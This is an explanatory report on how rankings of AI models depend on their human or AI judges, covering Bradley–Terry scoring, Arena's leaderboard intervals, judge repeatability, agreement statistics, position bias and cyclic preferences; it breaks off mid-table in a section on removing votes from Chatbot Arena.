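# Judge reliability in AI evaluation: how much model rankings depend on the judge

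## How judged rankings are made

A judged ranking orders AI models by opinions of their answers. A multiple-choice test can be scored with an answer key, but most requests to chatbots, such as writing a travel article or summarizing a meeting, have no single correct answer, so evaluators ask a judge which answer is better. The judge may be a person or another AI model. A statistical model turns the verdicts, often thousands of them, into one score per AI model, and sorting the scores gives the ranking. A model's rank depends on the judges as well as the model, so the order may change if other judges read the same answers.

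### From a prompt to a table

Each item in the benchmark is a prompt or problem, such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Two candidate models (the models under evaluation) each write an answer. A judge reads both answers and picks one or calls a tie, and the evaluator records the verdict. After repeating this for enough items, the evaluator fits a score for each candidate and ranks the candidates by score.

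Judges influence a ranking before and after the verdict, as well as through the verdict itself. On Arena, the public website that grew out of Chatbot Arena, visitors type their own prompts and then vote on two anonymous answers, so the judges choose the questions as well as the winners. The operator then decides which votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one filter that removes about 10% of all votes by thinning out repeated prompts, and another that removes less than 4% by dropping conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name. An AI classifier identifies those conversations, so the leaderboard of human votes also depends partly on an AI model's judgment.

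Anyone making a ranking also has to decide how to treat ties. In mid-November 2026, the leading model in Arena's main text table had 4,273 votes. In a version of the table that excluded ties, it had 3,309. Excluding ties also appears to move an Anthropic model from eleventh place to ninth, though no individual vote had changed.

### Scores, comparisons and answer keys

Judges can give a verdict in several formats. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main ones for judges that are large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots).

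In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a mark, such as 7 out of 10. A candidate's result is its average mark. This takes little work, since the judge reads each answer only once. But the marks depend on how strict the judge is, and if a judge gives nearly everything an 8, its marks barely distinguish the candidates. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute marks to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. They also expected that absolute marks would not reflect small differences between two good answers.

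Pairwise comparison avoids the question of strictness because the judge only picks the better of two answers. However, n candidates make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 candidates make 3 pairs and 427 make 90,951. Comparing every candidate with the same fixed baseline model reduces this to one comparison per candidate per item. Each candidate's score is then its win rate, the share of items on which the judge preferred it to the baseline. But candidates are never compared directly with each other, and how much the judge likes the baseline's style affects every score. If the baseline is weak, all the good candidates win nearly every time, so their scores are close together at the top of the ranking.

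All of these can express a preference, which differs from checking against a known answer. A judge who accepts 41 for a sum whose answer is 42 has made a mistake. A preference for the chattier of two travel articles can't be marked wrong in that way, though it may be a poor guide to what the evaluator wanted to know. In practice a judgement can involve both, because a judge choosing between two maths solutions should notice if one is wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions in both orders, for a total of 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of them. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution. The sample is tiny, but the model was the same throughout and only the instructions changed. In this report, "AI judge" therefore means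 the model together with its prompt, scale and settings.

AI judges include reward models, which developers train on human preferences to output a score, and ordinary chatbots given a judging prompt. They are faster and cheaper than human judges, but when the evaluator wants to know what people prefer, human verdicts measure it directly. A hybrid judge combines the two. For example, an AI judge might mark 10,000 answers while people mark 300 of the same answers, and the evaluator uses the 300 human marks to correct the AI judge's average.

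These methods took their current form in 2023 and 2024. Zheng and colleagues introduced two benchmarks in 2023. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and typically uses an AI judge. Chatbot Arena uses votes from the public and collected around 30,000 in its first month. They reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other, which made AI judges look like a reasonable substitute. AlpacaEval, also from 2023, uses an AI judge to compare each candidate with a fixed baseline on a set of instructions, and a later version adjusts the win rate for answer length. Arena-Hard, from 2024, uses an AI judge to compare candidates with a baseline on difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena's users, in order to approximate the human ranking without waiting for new votes.

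### The Bradley–Terry model

When many candidates meet in many different pairs, raw win rates mislead, because a model that has faced weak opponents will look strong. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each candidate i a strength θi and assuming that

P(i beats j) = exp(θi) / (exp(θi) + exp(θj)).

The fitting procedure searches for the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every θ doesn't change them, and the evaluator has to fix the zero point by convention.

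Leaderboards usually show strengths on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. With an average of 1000, the conversion is

Ri = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θi ≈ 1000 + 173.7 × θi,

and the probability becomes 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400)). A lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 4 points means 50.6%.

The formula has a θ for each candidate but no term for the judge, so the judges' tastes become part of the candidates' estimated strengths. An evaluator who suspects a particular taste can add a term for it. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added terms for answer length and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With a term for length alone, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j becomes θi − θj + β × (difference in length). If voters prefer longer answers, β accounts for that preference,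 and θ estimates how the candidates would compare at equal length.

Arena used the same method in May 2026, after it began inserting two-model battles into ordinary one-model chats. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to adjust for each effect. This method works only for preferences that someone has thought to measure. Some statistical models go further and give each judge its own parameters. They are covered later, with panels.

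### Three models and two judges

An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge. Three candidate models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each answer the same 30 prompts. Two judges read the same 90 answers and compare every pair of answers to each prompt, with no ties. Cedar writes long answers, which Judge 2 favors and Judge 1 does not.

| Wins over 30 prompts | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
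| Ash against Birch | 20–10 | 20–10 |
| Ash against Cedar | 24–6 | 10–20 |
| Birch against Cedar | 20–10 | 6–24 |

The numbers fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. For Judge 1, the values of exp(θ) for Ash, Birch and Cedar are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Ash's win rate is therefore 4/(4 + 2) against Birch, or 20 wins in 30, and 4/(4 + 1) against Cedar, or 24 in 30. For Judge 2, the ratio is 2 : 1 : 4. Doubling exp(θ) adds 120 points on the Elo-like scale.

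| Rank | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash, 1120 | Cedar, 1120 |
| 2 | Birch, 1000 | Ash, 1000 |
| 3 | Cedar, 880 | Birch, 880 |

Cedar goes from last under Judge 1 to first under Judge 2, even though the judges could agree on as many as 62 of their 90 verdicts (69%). With that much agreement, Judge 2 favors Cedar in all 28 disagreements. If the same number of disagreements were spread randomly across the pairs, they would largely cancel out. An agreement rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether two judges would produce the same ranking, which matters for the agreement statistics in the next section. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline does not solve the problem. With Birch as the baseline, Ash wins 67% of its comparisons under both judges, while Cedar wins 33% under Judge 1 and 80% under Judge 2.

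Real judges differ in this way too. When Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates of six models under several judges, Claude-v1's win rate was 25% higher when it was the judge than when humans were. They had too little data to call this favouritism. Whatever the cause, Claude-v1's place in a ranking would have depended on the judge.

### Reliability, validity and bias

Reliability is how consistent the judgments would be if someone repeated the measurement with the same judge or with others. If an AI judge compares the same 100 pairs of answers twice and reverses its verdict on 30, its reliability is poor, and a ranking based on a single run depends partly on chance.

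Validity is how closely the judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts could be close to worthless to an evaluator who wants to know which answers are factually accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt made GPT-4 more consistent, but warned that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate.

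Bias is a systematic error in one direction. For example, a judge might score accuracy well but give one mark too many, out of ten, to any answer with bullet points. A model that always uses bullet points would then score one mark too high on average, however many items are judged, because adding items reduces random error but not bias. Bias lowers validity, but a judge that decides by tossing a coin has low validity without being biased.

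Reliability is usually easier to check than validity, because repeating a measurement doesn't require knowing the right answer. Checking validity requires an outside standard, and for open-ended prompts people may disagree about what that standard is.

### Arena in 2026 and what its intervals cover

Chatbot Arena left LMSYS to become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text table listed 427 models based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). It has separate tables for search, images, video, documents and web development, among others. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed and usually collects more. Only votes cast before the voter learns the models' names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, is public, so anyone can refit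 the scores on the data the company has released.

Arena prints a confidence interval, a raw rank and a "rank spread" beside each score. Arena's *ranking method* defines the spread from the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. For the week to 15 November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1526 ± 10, Gemini 4 Argon at 1522 ± 5 and Muse Wonder at 1511 ± 6. Carbon's interval starts at 1516 and both of the others reach above that, so its spread runs from 1 to 3. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon corresponds to winning about 506 of 1,000 votes between the two, so reversing six of those wins would erase it.

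The intervals are an improvement on a bare list of ranks, but they cover less than many readers will suppose. Until July 2025 Arena computed them by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the recorded battles, refitting the scores, repeating this many times and measuring how much the scores vary. A formula now gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Both methods measure the uncertainty that comes from which battles happened to be recorded, but not how much the scores depend on the tastes of the people who voted.

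In the invented example, Judge 1 prefers Ash to Cedar on 80% of 30 prompts, with a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 94%. Judge 2 prefers Ash on 33% of them, with an interval of roughly 16% to 50%. If these rates held over 3,000 prompts, the intervals would shrink to about 79–81% and 32–35%. Each interval would be about a tenth as wide, but the judges would still rank Ash and Cedar in opposite orders.

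For estimating uncertainty, a crowd is better than a single judge because each new vote may come from a new person, so the confidence interval includes some of the variation between people. How much it includes depends on who votes and how often. Arena lets visitors vote as many times as they like, and a calculation that treats votes as independent counts a hundred votes from one person as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Resampling existing votes also cannot add the views of people who never visit the site.

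Sometimes the judges themselves change. In March 2026 Arena restricted voting on videos to the person who had written the prompt. Previously, other members of its Discord community could vote too. An interval computed from the old votes describes the preferences of the earlier group of voters and doesn't show how the new group will vote.

AI judges now also contribute to the scores. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, partly by signals in their recorded sessions, such as whether the user had to correct them. One signal is based on failed commands in bash, a text interface for controlling a computer. In October, Arena replaced the fixed rules for detecting these failures with an AI judge, because the rules had flagged some correct commands and missed some real errors. Many models changed position in that table. Arena changed the scoring formula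 in the same update, so the announcement alone does not show how much of the change came from the new judge.

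## Whether a judge repeats itself and agrees with others

Before trusting a ranking, an evaluator can test the judge. The easiest test is to submit the same two answers again and see whether the verdict changes. The evaluator can also reword the judging prompt, use a different judge, or compare the verdicts with reference labels, which are judgments that the evaluator treats as correct. The comparison with labels is the main check on validity, and it depends on the quality of the labels. The other tests mostly measure reliability.

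### Asking the same judge again

An AI judge can give different verdicts on identical input because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable word every time, though small numerical differences on the provider's servers can still change the output.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate for a task is the share of trials that went against the most common verdict. If a judge picks A 40 times, picks B 8 times and declares a tie twice, the flip rate is 20%.

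The average flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks were near the average. The two judges had median rates of 4% and 6%, yet each had a rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one reasoning task. A rate can exceed 50% because a judge can also call a tie, and with three possible outcomes the most common verdict can have less than half the votes.

One remedy is to run the judge several times and take a majority vote. To estimate how many runs this takes, Yagubyan drew small samples from the 50 trials and checked how often a sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time.

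| Tasks | Repeats for a 90% match | Repeats for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| Flip rate below 10% (14 tasks) | 1 | 3 |
| Flip rate of 10% or more (15 tasks) | 15 | More than 50 |

The figure of 11 is an average over tasks that need very different numbers of repeats. Suppose there are no ties. If a judge picks A in 90% of trials, a majority vote of three repeats picks A 97% of the time. If it picks A in only 60% of trials, a vote of three picks A 65% of the time, a vote of eleven about 75%, and reaching 95% takes about 65 repeats. So it makes sense to run every item a few times and use the remaining repeats on items where the verdicts split, which is roughly what Yagubyan recommends.

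Both judges came from one company, so the numbers may not apply to other judges. The answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges marked them separately. Flips are probably rarer when one answer is clearly better. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the flip rate includes flips caused by any preference for the first or second position. At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but if the order still varied in those trials, a position preference could have caused some of them.

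Marks out of ten also vary between runs. Marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, while the average gap between the marks for the two answers to a task was 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If each answer is marked only once, an 8 for one and a 9 for the other is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

Repeating a judgment measures only that judge's own noise. A vote over 50 repeated judgments shows which verdict the judge tends towards, but that verdict may be wrong.

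### Rewording the prompt or the answer

Yagubyan also tried two judging prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. On ten tasks, with 20 trials per prompt, the majority winner changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. The votes may have been close in some of these cases, but an evaluator who ran only one prompt 20 times would not have known that the wording mattered.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt wording on a larger scale. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve AI judges compared the same pairs under three prompts, and the study ranked the judges, not the candidate models, by how well they matched the humans. Each prompt produced 35 rankings, one for each combination of language and criterion. The same judge came first under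 all three prompts in only 4 of the 35 combinations.

Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that compares whole rankings. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In the previous section's invented example, the two judges both put Ash above Birch but disagreed about the other two pairs, so tau is 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33. In PRIMEAPE, the average tau between prompts was 0.59, which means about 80% of pairs kept their order. Leaving out three weak judges, which often failed to give a readable verdict and ranked near the bottom whatever the prompt, lowered the average to 0.47.

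The judges' ranks changed more than their scores did. On average, the prompt that Mikhailov and colleagues chose for each language was within 1.1 points out of 100 of the best prompt, and both prompts put the same judge first overall. The non-English sets are also small, with 86 to 200 pairs each. Each judge answered only once per prompt, so some of the reordering may be the run-to-run noise that Yagubyan measured.

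An evaluator can also keep the prompt fixed and alter the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software for this released by RAND, an American research organisation. The software uses a language model to alter benchmark answers. Some changes should not affect the judge's verdict, such as extra blank lines, a paraphrase, or a longer version with the same content. Others should reverse it, such as rewriting a harmless answer so that it breaks the rules. The software also submits identical copies of answers to measure noise.

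Dev and colleagues ran the tests on four judges and four benchmarks. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, where the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict about harmful content, the judges gave the expected verdict 61% to 79% of the time on average. On PERSUADE, where the judge marks school essays from 1 to 6, the range was 37% to 53%. An exact match is harder on a six-point scale, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean the judges were worse at marking essays.

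Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in wording. The HarmBench results support this, since judges averaged 50% to 62% on the formatting tests and 72% on paraphrases. But on FORTRESS, the judges did better on formatting than on paraphrases. On PERSUADE, they averaged 35% to 53% on formatting but only 37.5% on identical copies, so the formatting may have had little to do with the low scores. Each of these three benchmarks had ten items, so one item can change a judge's score on a test by ten percentage points.

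The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations that the software had inserted and wrongly flagged 1 of the 16 records that the software had edited to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4. Judging the original records again would not have revealed these errors. The software can detect them because it makes the edits and so has an expected verdict for each edited record. This means the test is also partly a check on validity.

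### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest way to compare two judges is raw agreement, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. It can be high even for judges who ignore the answers. Two judges who each call 80% of answers good at random will agree on about 68% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance,

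κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose two judges read 200 answers. Both call 145 good and both call 25 bad, so their raw agreement is 170/200, or 85%. They disagree on the other 30, and each judge calls 15 of those good. Each judge therefore calls 160 answers (80%) good, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. The judges achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

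Kappa can be misleading when one verdict is very common. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items have a kappa of about −0.05. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement with two alternatives, Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa). With two labels, PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, and the same raters score 0.80. PABAK reflects how often the raters agree, while the low kappa is a sign that they may be unable to identify the rare cases. Readers can calculate either measure if the counts for each combination of verdicts are published.

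Kappa suits two judges who choose between categories. For ordered marks, a weighted version penalises a disagreement between 2 and 9 more than one between 8 and 9. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a nine-level scale for the severity of factual errors. Its two AI judges had a kappa of 0.29 when the penalty was proportional to the distance between their marks, and 0.37 when it was proportional to the square of that distance. The paper's main result still held in a leave-one-out check, partly because the final scores averaged the two judges.

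Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing, and the evaluator can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. It can also measure repeatability if the evaluator treats each run of one judge as a separate judge.

Rank correlation is useful when only the order of the scores matters, because it ignores how strict each judge is. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation also ignores a constant difference in strictness. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash gave scores about 0.12 higher on average than either of two DeepSeek models, yet its correlations with them were 0.78 and 0.90. This difference does little harm if one judge scores every candidate, but if Gemini scored half the candidates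 and DeepSeek the rest, the candidates Gemini scored would have an advantage.

Real AI judges agree moderately with each other. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of 29 tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. Each verdict came from 50 trials, so random noise can explain only a little of the disagreement. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports kappas of 0.51 to 0.70 between three AI judges that assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis, and kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 between those judges and a consensus of human raters.

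Disagreement between two judges shows that the choice of judge matters, but not which judge is right. Agreement doesn't show that either is right, since both may make the same mistakes. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with the human annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human gave a different one, most often because the human saw a tie and the judges picked a winner. Only one person labelled each pair, so some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes.

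### Checking against reference labels

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but that figure leaves out ties. On the first turn of MT-Bench conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties and inconsistent verdicts lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. By either measure, GPT-4 agrees with a person about as often as a second person does, but readers who saw only the 85% could easily mistake it for how often the judge was right.

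In the largest recent test, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges in March and April 2026. It used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which has human preferences; JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for correctness in areas such as maths and coding; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but on MT-Bench chance explains only part of the gap, and most of it seems to come from how ties are treated. Their raw figure leaves out items that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all three verdicts. They put chance agreement at about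 a third, so a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 or so that they report. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included.

The human figures may also explain why the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close together. If chance agreement is a third, the 63% agreement between people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, so they agreed with a typical human judge about as well as another human would. That leaves little room for a better AI judge to score noticeably higher.

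JudgeBench separates the judges much more, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88, and puts them in a different order.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |

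Llama 3.3 70B fell the furthest, dropping 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench. (The abstract gives a maximum of 14, but the full table of ranks shows 15.) Its high rank on MT-Bench meant little, since the fifth and fifteenth judges differed by only 0.03 in kappa. Its raw agreement on JudgeBench was 66%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. MT-Bench would therefore be little help to an evaluator choosing a judge for maths answers.

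Even when experts write the labels, a judge's agreement rate depends on what counts as the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

### High repeatability with bias

Norman and colleagues also ran some of the judges three to five times on the same items. Repeatability on MT-Bench was high, with an average alpha of 0.94. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha, 0.992, but when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no position bias. Swapping the order changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and chose one position 62.5% of the time.

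These were the two extreme cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.958 and almost no position bias, so a highly repeatable judge isn't necessarily biased. But it can be, because a judge that always picks the first answer will repeat itself perfectly as long as the order stays the same.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found far lower repeatability than Norman and colleagues did on the same benchmark. Over three runs, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of items. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning, while Haldar and Hockenmaier left random sampling on and used a subset of 761 items. These results are not fixed properties of AI judges, so an evaluator has to measure repeatability at the settings that will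 produce the ranking.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that setting the temperature to 0 did not make the verdicts more accurate. They asked the three judges whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
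| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (derived model) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off made each judge repeatable but very slightly less accurate than its average sampled run. Voting over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but Llama was still not much better than chance.

### Verdicts that go round in a circle

A judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, so no ranking of the three answers can match them all. The Bradley–Terry model gives each candidate a single strength, so it cannot represent such a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A equally often, the model gives all three equal strengths.

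In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) counted how often AI judges' preferences between news summaries formed a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Eight systems summarised each of 30 articles, and four judges compared every pair of summaries of the same article three times. Each article's eight summaries form 56 groups of three, and a judge choosing at random would produce a circle in about a quarter of them. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of groups contained a circle, but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one. For fluency, up to 67% of articles did.

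Even a low rate of circles per group can affect many articles, because each article has 56 groups. Llama 3.1 70B had circles in 0.8% of groups, or about one for every two articles. If these fell at random, roughly 36% of articles would have at least one, and 33% did. Mistral Small had circles in 4.1% of groups. Random scattering would put them in about 90% of articles, but they appeared in 50%. They were concentrated in certain articles, the worst of which had circles in 30% of its groups, slightly more than coin-tossing would produce.

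These circles had little effect on the overall ranking. Gupta and Kumar tried methods that remove them by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but the resulting rankings were not consistently closer to the human ranking than those based on plain win rates. They conclude that the circles are still useful for finding articles that need a human judge.

How often a judge's preferences form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, varies with the judge and the task. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Scores given to each answer separately cannot form a circle, because numbers have an order, but they can conflict with direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that score one answer lower than another but prefer it when they compare the two directly.

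A judge that produces few circles can still be inaccurate. For example, the judge from the previous section that always picks the longer answer would never produce a circle. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), pairwise judges that reasoned step by step were more accurate but produced more circles.

### Consistent reasons and Arena-Hard Auto

A judge's explanation can match its verdict well even when the verdict is wrong. This gives evaluators who ask for explanations reason to doubt that a sensible one indicates a sound judgment. In PRIMEAPE, human readers saw only the judges' explanations, without the answers, and had to say which answer each explanation favoured. Where the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of explanations and the human one from 2%.

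A judge's scores on individual criteria can also fail to explain its overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena-Hard Auto, an AI-judged benchmark built from 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts. Four AI judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If a judge follows this rubric, its scores on the five criteria should largely predict its verdict. The paper tested this with regressions, including one that allowed for interactions between criteria. The share of variation in the verdicts that remained unexplained was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup.

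Part of the unexplained variation could be legitimate. The prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count in each domain, so correctness might matter most for a maths problem and style for a poem. A single formula fitted to all the prompts would miss these differences even if the judge followed its instructions. They seem unlikely to account for 91%, but they make the figures an upper estimate of how far the judges departed from the rubric.

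The five criteria also produced nearly the same rankings. The rank correlation between most pairs was above 0.93, so the five sets of scores contained little more information than one. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. The correlations could also be high because strong models write answers that are better in most respects. Testing the judges on answers that do well on one criterion and badly on another, such as a correct but rambling answer, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

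The published ranking shows none of this. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts strong preferences three times, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. After that step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the original verdicts. Combining hundreds of verdicts should bring some improvement because it cancels random errors, but a bias can remain without being visible in the final table.

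When Feuer and colleagues had the judges score each criterion in a separate request, the scores changed considerably but the order of the models did not. The benchmark's developers also report that its rankings correlate strongly with human rankings. This is evidence that the order reflects what Chatbot Arena's voters like, but it does not show that it reflects the five criteria, because judges and voters who both liked long answers would produce the same correlation.

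## Human judges and how rankings change with the voters

Evaluators often check AI judges against human verdicts, but people also disagree with each other. On MT-Bench, two people gave the same verdict only 63% of the time when ties counted. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes, which can make a ranking wrong. Some also comes from people wanting different things from an answer, so two groups of voters can have different rankings that are both correct.

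### Carelessness, missing knowledge and taste

A voter can make an error by clicking the wrong button, or by carefully reading two answers to a chemistry question and picking the wrong one because it sounds more confident. The first voter would change the vote after a second look, and the second would change it after learning more chemistry. A voter who prefers a short travel article to a long one has made no error. If the evaluator wants to know what people like, that vote is correct data, even if most people would have voted the other way.

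To measure carelessness, an evaluator can show voters the same pair of answers twice, some time apart and in the opposite order. If each vote goes wrong independently with probability e, voters contradict themselves on 2e(1 − e) of the repeats, so if they do so 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%. This estimate is too high when voters have no preference, because they may choose differently each time without making a mistake. The evaluator can also check for carelessness by including some pairs in which one answer is obviously worse.

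Measuring gaps in judges' knowledge requires items with known answers, ideally judged by both experts and ordinary voters. Having a person judge the same item twice doesn't reveal these gaps, because someone with a mistaken belief will give the same wrong verdict both times. On questions with no correct answer, the disagreement that remains between self-consistent judges is due to taste.

Random mistakes mainly shrink the gaps between models. If 10% of votes were coin tosses, a model that should win 64% of its comparisons would win 62.6%, and a 100-point lead on the Elo-like scale would fall to about 90. With enough votes the order would stay the same, but with fewer, models with similar scores can change places. Zhao, Rush and Goyal found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change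 Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

### Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Trying every set is impractical, since 57,477 votes already contain about 1.65 billion pairs of votes. They used a faster method:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and note which model comes first. (The method works for the top 5 or top 10 as well.)
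2. Compare the leader with each other model, starting with the one closest to it in score.
3. For each vote, estimate how much the gap between the two models would change if that vote counted slightly less.
4. Select the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen share of the data.
5. Remove them, refit the scores and check whether the order has changed. If it hasn't, try the next pair of models.

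The last step prevents false alarms because every reported change comes from an actual refit. But the method can miss votes that matter only in combination, so there may be a smaller set than the one it finds.

Surprising results have the most influence. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model sets each model's strength so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number. If a strong model lost a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning, removing that loss lowers its expected wins by 0.95 and leaves its actual wins unchanged, so its strength has to rise to make the two equal again. Removing a loss to an equally strong model lowers its expected wins by only 0.5.

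| Benchmark | Judges | Votes removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
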